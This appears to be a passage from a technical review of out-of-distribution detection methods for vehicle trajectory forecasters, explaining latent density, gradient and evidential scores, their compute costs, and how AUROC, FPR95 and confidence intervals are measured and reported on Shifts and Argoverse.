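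For classifiers, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and level with an ensemble at OOD detection. But SNGP doesn't capture the disagreement between separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, by Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, presents SHIFT, a newer forecaster that combines a variant of SNGP with expectations derived from written traffic rules. They tested it on nuScenes, including transfer between locations. This forecaster is unrelated to Yandex's Shifts dataset or the simulated SHIFT dataset.

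### A mixture model of latent features

Wiederer and colleagues fit a probability distribution directly to the encoder's output. Their encoder, taken from HiVT, produces 128 numbers for each vehicle from the tracks and lanes within 50 metres. After training the forecasting model, they freeze it, compute the features h of the training data and fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of C bell curves in 128 dimensions:

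q(h) = Σ_c φ_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

The weights φ_c, centres μ_c and covariance matrices Σ_c come from the EM algorithm. It alternates between assigning the feature vectors to the bell curves and refitting the curves to their assigned vectors. For a new vehicle, the OOD score is

s(h) = −log q(h)

Wiederer and colleagues provide code that fits the detector to an already trained forecasting model without changing its forecasts. The mixture has 99,078 parameters, or 6 × (128² + 128 + 1), so each of its six components has a weight, a centre and a full covariance matrix. These matrices can represent unusual combinations of features as well as unusual individual values.

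The number of components was set to six, out of eight values tried between 1 and 16, because six gave the highest AUROC on the Shifts development set. Choosing the number this way requires OOD labels, which an engineer normally wouldn't have. On a new Argoverse split, a tester could instead choose the number that gives the highest likelihood on held-out ID data.

The score is based on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have a low density, but rare familiar inputs also have a low density. If left turns form a component with a weight of 0.01 and stationary cars form one with a weight of 0.5, the difference in weights alone makes the score for left turns 3.9 higher. Such a grouping is plausible, because Pustynnikov and Eremeev found that their encoder's features clearly separated stationary cars, left turns, right turns and driving straight on. Parked cars in Ann Arbor may then fall in the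 dense cluster of parked cars from Moscow and get a low score.

The number of features also matters. For a single bell curve with independent features, the score is half the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations, plus a constant. Over 128 features, this part has an average of 64 and a variance of 64 for ID inputs. Suppose a new city moves one feature by three standard deviations and leaves the other 127 unchanged. The average rises to 68.5 and the variance to 73, so

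AUROC ≈ Φ(4.5 / √(64 + 73)) ≈ 65%

where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve. A detector that used only the affected feature would reach 98%. A clear change in one feature can thus largely disappear in the ordinary variation of the others. Real latent features depend on each other, so the loss is probably smaller in practice, but a low AUROC for this kind of detector doesn't prove that the features contain no trace of the shift.

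### One-class methods on latent features

Other methods model the distribution of the training features without assuming it is a mixture of a few Gaussians. De Vita and colleagues used three of these methods as baselines on Argoverse 1, fitting each to HiVT's latent features.

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small bump on each of the n training vectors hᵢ and adds them up. With Gaussian bumps of width b, the score is

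s(h) = −log [ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / (2b²)) ]

plus a constant. The width b determines what counts as close. If it is very large, the score mostly measures the distance from the overall centre. If it is small, only the nearest training vectors count. In 128 independent dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, two random vectors are typically about 16 apart. With b = 1, a training vector at distance 13 contributes e⁴³ times as much as one at 16, so the estimate is little more than a nearest-neighbour search.

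A one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) learns a boundary around most of the training data. Its score also adds up similarities to training vectors, but only to a selected group of them, the support vectors:

s(h) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ k(h, hᵢ)

Here k is a similarity function, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. The user chooses ν, which is an upper limit on the share of training vectors outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share of support vectors. With ν = 0.1 and 200,000 training scenes, the method has to keep at least 20,000 of them as support vectors.

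An isolation forest estimates how easy it is to separate an input from the rest. It builds many trees, each from a small random sample of training vectors. Each branch picks a random feature and a random value at which to divide the vectors. An unusual input tends to end up alone after a few divisions. If E is its average path length, the score is

s = 2^(−E / c)

where c is the typical path length for the sample size, about 10.2 for 256 vectors. An input with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5, and one with a path of 5 scores 0.71.

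Because each branch uses only one feature, an isolation forest is poor at finding unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as the snowy T-junction from earlier. It can also miss a single abnormal feature, because a path with eight branches has only a 6% chance of using a given feature out of 128. Trees whose paths don't use the abnormal feature add only noise to the average.

Another option is principal component analysis, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes for classifiers. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, then scores a new input by how far its features lie from the space those directions span. This can detect inputs that break the usual relationships between features, but it misses an extreme value along one of the main directions.

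### The gradient of a past forecast

De Vita and colleagues start from the observation that a forecasting loss requires the true path, which isn't yet available for the future but is available for the past. They train a second decoder to predict the later half of the observed track from the earlier half:

1. Keep the encoder of the trained forecasting model fixed.
2. Split the observed track. Shifts has 25 observed positions, divided into 12 and 13, and Argoverse 1 has 20, divided into 10 and 10.
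3. Add positions by linear interpolation, so that the earlier half has the length the encoder expects and the later half has the length of a normal forecast.
4. Train the new decoder to predict the later half as a Gaussian mixture, using the negative log-likelihood as the loss L.
5. For a test input, compute L and its gradient with respect to h_L, the input to the decoder's last layer.
6. Use the length of that gradient as the OOD score, S = ‖∇L‖₂.

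The score therefore measures surprise only in the last 2.5 seconds of observed motion in Shifts and the last second in Argoverse 1. It does not cover turns that begin later. An unfamiliar map can still affect the score because the encoder uses the map.

The interpolation changes the motion that the encoder receives. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 2 metres per step in Shifts. After the method interpolates its 12 positions to 25, the car covers only 0.92 metres per step, which corresponds to 4.6 m/s. The new decoder can learn to handle this, but the fixed encoder was not trained on interpolated tracks. The Shifts encoder also receives velocities and accelerations, so a tester should check whether the code rescales them to match the positions.

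#### Why the gradient and the loss can disagree

One coordinate with a Gaussian forecast is enough to show the difference. Let e be the distance between the predicted mean μ and the true value, and σ the predicted spread. As Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, derive, the loss without its constant and the size of its gradient with respect to μ are

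L = log σ + e² / (2σ²)

|∂L/∂μ| = e / σ²

| | Car at a junction | Car on a straight road |
|---|---|---|
| Error e | 2 m | 0.5 m |
| Predicted spread σ | 1 m | 0.25 m |
| Error in standard deviations, e/σ | 2 | 2 |
| Loss | 2 | 0.61 |
| Gradient | 2 | 8 |

Both forecasts are wrong by the same amount relative to their predicted spread, but the loss ranks the car at the junction as more unusual, while the gradient ranks the car on the straight road higher. The gradient multiplies the error by the forecast's precision, 1/σ², so a small error counts heavily when the model was confident. The log σ term, by contrast, lowers the loss for confident forecasts. The gradient score can therefore detect shifts that the loss misses, such as small deviations in motion that was easy to predict in the training city.

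The same property also makes the score partly rank inputs by how predictable their motion is. If the spreads are accurate, the average error is about 0.8σ and the average gradient is about 0.8/σ. A nearly stationary car with a spread of 5 centimetres then has an average gradient of about 16, and a car at a junction with a spread of 2 metres has one of about 0.4, although both are ordinary ID cases. A tester can check how much of the result comes from this effect by using 1/σ alone as the OOD score, which leaves out the error.

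An OOD input can even have a smaller gradient than an ID input. If the decoder predicts a spread of 2 metres for an unfamiliar turn and is wrong by 2 metres, the gradient is 0.5. A familiar car with an error and spread of 0.2 metres has a gradient of 5. De Vita and colleagues found that OOD inputs often had smaller gradients than ID inputs on Argoverse. Training can encourage wide spreads because the Gaussian loss gives less weight to examples with a large predicted variance. Seitzer and colleagues found that a network can leave hard examples poorly fitted and predict a wide spread for them instead.

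#### From one coordinate to the full score

A real forecast has many time steps and several possible paths. For path k at step t, the gradient with respect to the mean is

rₖ · (μₖₜ − yₜ) / σₖₜ²

where yₜ is the true position, and rₖ is the share of the total likelihood that path k provides. Paths that don't explain the observed motion contribute almost nothing. Early time steps usually have the smallest spreads and can dominate the total. An error of 0.1 metres with a spread of 0.1 gives a gradient of 10, while an error of 4 metres with a spread of 2 gives a gradient of 1.

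The last layer outputs the weights and spreads as well as the means. If δ is the gradient with respect to all these outputs and the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the score is ‖Wᵀδ‖. The gradient with respect to W itself has length ‖δ‖ · ‖h_L‖, so it also depends on the size of the features. De Vita and colleagues describe the score in their summary as a gradient with respect to the decoder's final layer, but their formula takes the gradient with respect to that layer's input. The two can rank inputs differently, so a reimplementation should follow the formula.

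The choice of distribution matters even more. The standard HiVT model predicts Laplace distributions, whose loss contains |e|/b, where e is the error and b is the spread. The gradient of this term with respect to the mean has magnitude 1/b for any nonzero error, so that part of the score would contain no information about the size of the error. De Vita and colleagues specify a Gaussian mixture, and anyone adding their method to an existing HiVT model should make sure the new decoder uses one too.

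#### Gradient scores in image classification

Gradient-based OOD detection comes from image classifiers, where the loss determines whether ID or OOD inputs are expected to have larger gradients. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, use a loss that compares the classifier's output with a uniform distribution over all classes. ID images have larger gradients under this loss because their outputs are more confident and therefore further from uniform. De Vita and colleagues cite this work for the opposite pattern, larger gradients on shifted inputs. Huang and colleagues saw that pattern when they used the predicted class as the target. The forecasting loss is closer to this second version because its target is a real path.

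Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, question whether such methods need gradients. They show that the score of Huang and colleagues is the product of two simple quantities, the size of the features and the distance of the output from a uniform distribution. In their small-scale tests, the output distance alone reached an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for the full gradient score. The forecasting version allows a similar check, because δ follows directly from the errors, spreads and weights. A tester can compare the gradient score with e/σ, e/σ² and 1/σ to find out which quantity accounts for the score's performance.

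Research on generative models suggests another variant. The theory behind these scores divides the squared gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's probabilities are to the parameter. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) replaces the Fisher information with a constant to save computation, which leaves the plain gradient length. For the mean of a bell curve, the Fisher information is 1/σ², so the full version would give

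(e/σ²)² · σ² = e²/σ²

The two cars in the table would then both score 4. This version measures how unexpected the motion is relative to the predicted spread, without giving extra weight to confident forecasts. It would be a useful comparison on Shifts because it separates unexpected motion from predictable motion.

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) adds that a few layers can dominate the gradient of a whole network, so it recommends treating the layers separately. De Vita and colleagues use a single layer, which avoids this imbalance but ignores any information in the others.

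### Evidential forecasting

An evidential model predicts a distribution and also how much evidence supports it, in a single pass. Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, built such a forecaster from HiVT and trained it on both versions of Argoverse. For each coordinate, the network outputs four numbers: γ, ν, α and β. They describe a bell curve whose own mean and variance are uncertain:

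y ~ N(μ, σ²), with μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν) and σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

γ is the predicted position, and ν acts like a number of earlier observations supporting it. The two kinds of uncertainty are

data uncertainty = β / (α − 1)

model uncertainty = β / ((α − 1) · ν)

With α = 3 and β = 2, the data uncertainty is 1. If ν is 10, the model uncertainty is 0.1, and if ν is 0.5, it is 2. So the network can assign the same data uncertainty to a familiar junction with an unpredictable driver and to an unfamiliar junction, but a lower ν to the unfamiliar one.

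The network also outputs an evidence value αₖ for each of the K possible paths. It computes the uncertainty about which path the vehicle will take as K / Σₖ αₖ. With six paths, this uncertainty is 1 when every value is 1, and 0.1 when the values add up to 60. To get one number per vehicle, Marvi and colleagues add the two kinds of position uncertainty, average the sum over the time steps and paths, and multiply the result by the path uncertainty.

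This total is designed for general reliability. It includes data uncertainty, so it rises at ordinary junctions, as the simple spread does. A tester who wants an OOD score should also try the model uncertainty alone. Marvi and colleagues tested how well the total ranks forecasts by their error, but did not measure AUROC for OOD detection.

The method relies on ν being low for unfamiliar inputs. Its loss penalises strong evidence for wrong forecasts, but only on training data, so whether ν is low in a new city depends on how the network generalises. On Argoverse 2 validation scenes, Marvi and colleagues found higher uncertainty in sparse regions of the feature space. This is encouraging, but those scenes come from the same cities as the training data.

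Another approach, the Posterior Network, computes the evidence from the density of latent features, as *probly* describes, so the evidence falls in sparse regions by construction. The method was designed for classifiers, so a forecasting version would have to choose among a fixed set of paths or treat each manoeuvre as a class.

### Running costs

A self-driving car that updates its forecasts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per update to run all its software, so the extra computation per vehicle matters. The operation counts in the table are based on the published settings and an assumed 128 features per vehicle. The isolation forest has 100 trees, each built from a sample of 256.

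| Detector | Extra training | Extra work per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Four more networks | 400% more run time |
| Spread of one network | None | Almost none |
| SNGP | New output layers | About 4 million multiplications |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | Fit of six bell curves | 0.05 ms |
| KDE, Argoverse 1 | None, but stores all features | About 26 million multiplications |
| KDE, Shifts | None, but stores all features | About 720 million multiplications |
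| Isolation forest | 100 small trees | About 800 comparisons |
| Gradient score | A second decoder | 3 to 4 ms |
| Evidential model | New training of the forecaster | Almost none |

The latent mixture adds little computing time because it reuses features that the forecast needs anyway. Wiederer and colleagues found that the mixture and their error-predicting network together added 0.14 ms, or 5%, on an ordinary processor, bringing the complete forecast to about 3 ms.

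The gradient score can't reuse those features, because its encoder input is only the first half of the track. It needs another pass through the encoder, a pass through the second decoder and a gradient calculation, which together would roughly double the run time of a model like HiVT. De Vita and colleagues measured the 3 to 4 ms in a driving simulator with smaller Transformer networks, so the figure may differ on Shifts or Argoverse.

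Marvi and colleagues report 5.6 ms for a complete evidential forecast, almost nine times faster than dropout or an ensemble. Five forward passes would explain a factor of five. The rest of the difference may come from the clustering step that reduces the 30 sampled paths to a comparable number. An ensemble can run its networks in parallel, which takes less time but requires more hardware.

The main obstacle to using KDE is the size of the training set. Storing 5.6 million Shifts feature vectors takes about 2.9 gigabytes, and scoring a scene with 14 prediction requests takes around 10 billion multiplications. De Vita and colleagues left KDE and the OC-SVM out of their online simulator tests because both scale poorly, but kept the isolation forest, whose computational requirements don't grow with the amount of training data.

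## Measuring a detector

To test these detectors, a researcher computes OOD scores for inputs labelled ID and inputs labelled OOD, then measures how well the scores separate the two groups. Papers on Shifts and Argoverse usually report a single number, the AUROC. AUROC is reasonable for ranking detectors, but it doesn't show how many alarms a car would raise, and choices that papers often don't report can change it by ten points or more.

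### AUROC on five scores

To compute an AUROC by hand, a tester compares every OOD input with every ID input and finds the fraction of pairs in which the OOD input scores higher, counting a tie as half. Suppose a detector gives three ID inputs the scores 2, 5 and 6, and two OOD inputs the scores 4 and 9. The OOD input scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

| | ID input: 2 | ID input: 5 | ID input: 6 |
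|---|---|---|---|
| OOD input: 4 | OOD higher | ID higher | ID higher |
| OOD input: 9 | OOD higher | OOD higher | OOD higher |

The OOD input scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 67%.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the detection rate (the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags) against the false-alarm rate (the share of ID inputs that it flags) as the threshold falls. In the example, the alarm at 9 is correct and raises the detection rate to 1/2. The alarms at 6 and 5 are false and raise the false-alarm rate to 2/3. The alarm at 4 brings the detection rate to 1, and the one at 2 brings the false-alarm rate to 1. The area under the curve is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, the same as the result from counting pairs.

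The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 9 to 900 would leave it at 67%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, see this as a weakness because the AUROC can be 100% whether ID and OOD scores lie far apart or almost touch, and a wider gap gives an engineer more room to place a threshold. They propose a measure that averages the false-alarm rate and the share of missed OOD inputs over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Most scores for forecasting models are log densities or gradient lengths with no upper limit, so a tester would first have to map them to that range, and the result would depend on the mapping.

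### Error rates at one threshold

The most common measure at a single threshold is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95. It is the share of ID inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. The example has only two OOD inputs, so reaching 95% means catching both. This requires lowering the threshold to 4, which also flags the ID inputs at 5 and 6, so the FPR95 is 67%.

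Two driving papers use this definition: *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for unusual objects in camera images, and *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection* (2023), which works with vehicle tracks. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the opposite definition, in which the threshold has to accept 95% of ID inputs and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. In the example, the threshold then has to lie above 6, so the detector misses the OOD input at 4 and FPR95 is 50% instead of 67%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both versions in the literature, and some papers that don't specify which one they use.

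### What an AUROC means in practice

With an assumption about the shape of the scores, a reader can translate an AUROC into error rates. Suppose that ID and OOD scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

detection rate at 5% false alarms = Φ(d − 1.645)

false-alarm rate at 95% detection = Φ(1.645 − d)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The table includes the 56.8% that Wiederer and colleagues reached on Shifts and the 71% that De Vita and colleagues reported there for their gradient score. The last column assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and that 20% of inputs are OOD.

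| AUROC | d | OOD inputs caught at 5% false alarms | ID inputs flagged at 95% detection | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| 56.8% | 0.24 | 8% | 92% | 29% |
| 71% | 0.78 | 19% | 81% | 49% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 57% | 43% | 74% |
| 99% | 3.29 | 95% | 5% | 83% |

With a score of 71%, a detector that rarely raises false alarms misses four out of five OOD inputs, and one that catches nearly all of them also flags most ID inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, 200 would be OOD and 800 ID. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag 39 of the OOD inputs and 40 of the ID inputs, so about half of its alarms would be correct.

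The bell-curve assumption can be checked against results from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who tested two image detectors on three OOD datasets each, with thresholds that gave 5% false alarms. In five of the six cases, the formula predicts the share of missed OOD images to within one percentage point. In the sixth, with an AUROC of 89.9%, it predicts 44%, but the detector missed 51%. All six AUROCs are close to 90% or higher, so the formula could be less accurate for the weaker detectors used in forecasting.

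AUROC can be a very poor guide to error rates when the ID and OOD scores have different spreads. Suppose a new city has both unusually quiet and unusually hectic streets, so its OOD scores have the same mean as the ID scores but twice the spread. The AUROC is exactly 50%, yet a threshold with 5% false alarms catches 21% of OOD inputs, slightly more than the detector with an AUROC of 71% in the table. Catching 95% of OOD inputs would require flagging almost every ID input. A report should therefore include at least one error rate measured at a low false-alarm rate.

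The choice of measure may rarely change which detector ranks first. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared detectors for reinforcement learning agents on nine kinds of anomaly. For eight of them, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the lowest FPR95.

#### Choosing the threshold

FPR95 uses a threshold that nobody could set in a real car, because setting it requires labelled OOD inputs from the places where the car will drive. An engineer can instead use held-out ID data to find the threshold that gives, for example, 5% false alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold this way, or with a separate set of OOD data, and then using the same threshold for every OOD test set.

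Their results for ODIN, a detector for image classifiers, show how much the data used to set the threshold can matter. When they tuned the threshold on one of the test sets, ODIN had an error rate of 4.7%. When they set it using other OOD images, ODIN missed 0.5% of the OOD images in that test set but raised false alarms on 19.6% of ID images.

#### Rare OOD inputs

AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, about 4% of alarms from the detector with 71% would be correct, instead of 49%.

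The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) takes into account how rare OOD inputs are. It averages the share of alarms that are correct over all detection rates. A detector that guesses has an AUPR about equal to the share of OOD inputs. Guo and Su tested a method that accumulates evidence from forecast errors over time, using tracks they had altered to mislead the forecasting model. With one forecasting model, the method had an AUROC of 0.93 but an AUPR of 0.11. A baseline that was close to guessing had an AUPR of 0.008, which suggests that roughly 1% of the inputs were OOD. On Shifts, where about 20% of requests are OOD, guessing would give an AUPR of 0.20, so AUPRs from different test sets aren't comparable.

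A car that updates its forecasts for ten nearby vehicles ten times a second computes 100 scores a second, so even a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of five false alarms every second. Guo and Su therefore also measure the average time until a false alarm and the delay in detecting a change. The scenes in Shifts and Argoverse are too short to show how often a detector would raise false alarms over a whole drive.

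### Scenes or prediction requests

A tester can compute the AUROC over scenes or over prediction requests. Malinin and colleagues use requests. Wiederer and colleagues score each road user separately and give it the label of its scene. De Vita and colleagues define their score for one vehicle's track but describe it as a score for the traffic scene, so it is unclear which unit their AUROC uses.

The share of OOD data also depends on whether scenes or requests are counted. In the Shifts evaluation set, 27% of scenes are OOD, but only 20% of requests are, by the earlier estimate from displacement errors. The published averages of the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL) give the same share of requests with a smaller rounding error. For the single behavioural-cloning network, the average cNLL is 60.20 on ID requests, 98.82 on OOD requests and 67.93 on all requests, so the OOD share is (67.93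 − 60.20) / (98.82 − 60.20) = 20%.

Scoring a whole scene requires combining the scores of its requests, and the method used can change the AUROC a great deal. Averaging reduces random variation. If ten scores from a scene were independent, averaging them would multiply d by √10 and raise an AUROC of 56.8% per request to 71% per scene. Requests in the same scene are usually related, so the real gain would be smaller. With a correlation of 0.3 between scores, the AUROC per scene would be 61%. This doesn't show that De Vita and colleagues obtained their 71% by averaging, but readers can't compare the two published figures without knowing whether each was calculated per request or per scene.

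Using the highest score in each scene causes a different problem, because a scene with more requests has more chances of a high score. Suppose every Moscow scene has 15 requests, every OOD scene has ten, and a detector assigns scores at random. If we compare one scene of each kind, the highest of the 25 scores is equally likely to belong to any request, so it has a 10/25 chance of coming from the OOD scene. The AUROC is therefore 40%, although the scores contain no information. A tester who uses the maximum should compare scenes with similar numbers of requests.

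### Confidence intervals

Requests in one scene share the same streets, weather and nearby traffic, so ten requests from one scene provide less evidence than ten from different scenes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on language model tests, explains that the correct standard error depends on how strongly the items in a group are correlated. A perfectly correlated group counts as one observation, uncorrelated items each count separately, and partly correlated groups fall in between.

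On the Shifts evaluation set, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC near 50% would be about ±0.2 percentage points if all requests were independent, and about ±0.7 points if each scene counted as only one observation. Both intervals are much smaller than the gap between 56.8% and 71%, but the wider one matters when two detectors are one point apart. Both would be wider on a small Argoverse split.

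The simplest correct method is to resample whole scenes:

1. Draw as many ID scenes as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, and do the same for OOD scenes.
2. Keep all requests from each drawn scene together, and count a scene twice if it comes up twice.
3. Compute the AUROC.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two detectors, the tester computes both AUROCs on the same resampled scenes and takes the interval of the difference.

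Medical researchers face the same problem when they take several measurements from one patient or animal. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a paper on veterinary tests, explains that intervals from ordinary resampling then include the true AUROC less often than they should. In *Machine-Learning-Assisted Risk Stratification for Tuberculosis Infection in High-Risk Groups Receiving Immunosuppressive Therapy*, resampling patients instead of individual predictions made the interval about 2.6 times as wide. The repeated predictions for each patient were probably more alike than requests for different cars in one scene.

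For error rates at a fixed threshold, a formula can replace resampling. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, derive one for a broad class of measures. For the false-alarm rate p, it amounts to

standard error = √( Σᵢ (fᵢ − mᵢ · p)² ) / N

where ID scene i has mᵢ requests, of which the detector flags fᵢ, and N is the total number of ID requests. Suppose there are 100 scenes with ten requests each, and the detector flags every request in five scenes and none in the others. The false-alarm rate is 5%. Treating the 1,000 requests as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, but the formula gives 2.2, because the evidence really consists of five alarms in 100 scenes.

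An interval computed by resampling scenes doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Scenes from the same drive may also be related, so it is better to resample whole drives if the data shows which drive each scene came from. The interval also leaves out the variation between networks trained from different random starting points, and measuring that variation requires several training runs. Finally, the interval applies only to the cities in the test, so results from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor can't provide a useful interval for cities in general, however many scenes they include.

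### The direction of the score

Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 30% into 70%. A tester therefore has to decide before the test whether high or low scores mean OOD, and keep to that decision for every split.

Suppose a score simply rises with speed. It might reach 70% when fast cars are OOD and 30% when slow cars are OOD, which shows that it measures speed. If the tester decides separately for each test whether high or low scores indicate OOD inputs, the score reaches 70% both times and appears to detect unfamiliar driving in general. This matters for the gradient score because De Vita and colleagues often found smaller gradients for OOD inputs on Argoverse.

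Choosing the score's direction on development data is legitimate, but it can give the wrong answer. In one of Malinin and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of three behavioural-cloning networks had an AUROC of 46.7% on the Shifts development set and 50.9% on the evaluation set. A tester who had reversed the score because of the development result would have reported 49.1% on the evaluation set. The sampling error calculated above is too small to explain why the development result was so far below 50%. These networks were probably more confident in the development cities than in Moscow, so the best direction can depend on the city.

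### Tuning on OOD data

A detector is fully blind to a shift only if nobody used OOD data to design or adjust it. The detector of Wiederer and colleagues was not fully blind, because they chose the number of mixture components by AUROC on the development set. This probably improved its results only slightly, since they chose only one setting this way and tested the detector on different cities.

Tuning on the OOD test data themselves is a more serious problem, especially when the test set is small. With 200 ID and 200 OOD inputs, the AUROC of a useless detector has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A tester who tries eight unrelated useless detectors and reports the best one will get about 54% on average. Eight versions of the same detector have more similar scores, so the gain from chance is smaller.

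To tune a detector without data from other cities, a tester can create an artificial shift within the Moscow data, for example by holding out one type of manoeuvre from training. The final test in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor then still uses a kind of shift that the detector was not tuned on.

### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret or reproduce a detection score:

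1. **Split:** the rule that defines OOD, any scenes or vehicles left out, and the number of ID and OOD scenes and requests.
2. **Unit:** scenes or requests, and for scenes, how the tester combined the requests.
3. **Score:** the exact formula, which direction means OOD, and when the tester fixed that direction.
4. **Use of OOD data:** every setting chosen with OOD data, the source of those data and the number of options tried.
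5. **Results:** the AUROC, the detection rate at 5% false alarms, and FPR95 with its definition.
6. **Threshold:** the data used to set it, and whether it was the same for all OOD groups.
7. **OOD share:** the proportion in the test set, alongside any AUPR or share of correct alarms.
8. **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval from resampled scenes or drives, and the number of training runs.
9. **Simple baselines:** the AUROC of speed and of the number of vehicles, on the same inputs.
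10. **Groups:** separate results for each city or manoeuvre, and for moving and stationary vehicles.

AUROC doesn't show whether the flagged forecasts are wrong, so claims about forecast errors need a separate measure, such as a retention curve.

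## Reported results on the two datasets

On the official Shifts evaluation set, published AUROCs rose from just above 50% in 2021 to 71% in 2026. On Argoverse 1, the gradient score reached 70% to 79%, depending on which movement was missing from the training data. It is the only detector discussed here with results on both datasets.

| Year | Detector on Shifts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Path confidence, one to five networks | 50.9 to 52.8% |
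| 2021 | Path confidence, networks with dropout | 50.9 to 54.5% |
| 2021 | Error network, first place in the Shifts Challenge | 53.1% |
| 2021 | SNGP, second place in the Shifts Challenge | 54.0% |
| 2023 | Latent Gaussian mixture | 56.8% |
| 2023 | Latent Gaussian mixture, forecaster with fixed variance | 59.3% |
| 2026 | Gradient score | 71.0% |

### The 2021 baselines and the Shifts Challenge

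The highest baseline AUROC without dropout, 52.8%, comes from a single behavioural-cloning network. When Malinin and colleagues used five networks instead, AUROC fell to 52.1%, although the ensemble was better at ranking its forecasts by error.

The best detection result among the 2021 baselines was 54.5%, from five behavioural-cloning networks with dropout. Later papers compare their results only with the 50.9 to 52.8% range, so they slightly understate the 2021 baselines. However, 54.5% is the highest of 24 evaluation results, and the same set-up reached only 50.7% on the development set. Choosing the baseline with the best development score would have given about 52% on the evaluation set.

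None of these baselines uses disagreement between networks alone as the OOD score. On the temperature task in the same paper, scores that isolate disagreement reached 78 to 80%, compared with 66% for a score that also includes data uncertainty. Isolating disagreement might also help on the driving data, but Malinin and colleagues did not test it there.

The competition improved forecasts but hardly improved detection. Across all three tasks, 50 participants from 13 countries joined the development phase, and 17 teams and individuals went on to the evaluation phase, according to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*. Alexei Postnikov won the motion forecasting track, ahead of Pustynnikov and Eremeev.

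Yandex Research asked participants to detect shift using their models' uncertainty, but the final ranking used the area under a retention curve. This measure reflects both the size of the forecast errors and how well the uncertainty ranks them, and lower is better. The top two entries scored 2.571 and 2.619, while the best baseline scored 9.39. For shift detection, the same two entries had AUROCs of 53.1% and 54.0%, both below the best dropout baseline's 54.5%.

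Pustynnikov and Eremeev's results show how an entry could rank higher without detecting shift any better. They replaced a simple decoder with a Transformer, which lowered their retention area from 2.942 to 2.619. Their uncertainty model has its own encoder, so the OOD scores, and therefore the AUROC, presumably stayed the same.

Pustynnikov and Eremeev also conclude that their model can detect OOD examples, because its uncertainty rises with forecast error on the development data. They do not report an AUROC. The 54.0% AUROC comes from the competition's leaderboard, where Wiederer and colleagues looked it up in July 2023. It only weakly supports the conclusion, although Pustynnikov and Eremeev trained on only half of the data and might have done better with all of it.

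Some much higher AUROCs on Shifts measure how well uncertainty separates inaccurate forecasts from more accurate ones, rather than OOD scenes from ID scenes. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (Kose, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports 76.3% for a behavioural-cloning network, and 81.3% with an added loss that aligns uncertainty with error. It counts a forecast as inaccurate if its average error is above 1.6 metres, so both groups contain ID and OOD scenes. The published averages imply that about 12% of the requests were OOD, which matches the development set. On that set, Malinin and colleagues' single behavioural-cloning network reached 51.0% at separating ID from OOD.

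### Several scores on one forecasting network

The 2021 results reflect differences between forecasting networks as well as between detectors. Wiederer and colleagues reduced this problem by computing the older scores with their own network, HiVT*. The middle column below gives each score's result with a single network of its original design.

| OOD score | Original network | HiVT* |
|---|---|---|
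| Path confidence | 51.8 to 52.8% | 54.6% |
| SNGP | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Error network | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| Spread of the forecast | None | 50.3% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | None | 56.8% |

Path confidence improved on HiVT*, while SNGP and the error network got worse. The ranking also changed, with SNGP best on the original networks and path confidence best on HiVT*. A difference of one or two points between detectors on different networks is therefore poor evidence that one detector is better. Wiederer and colleagues report that the mixture beats SNGP's leaderboard figure by 2.8 points. With both on HiVT*, the mixture beats the best older score by 2.2 points.

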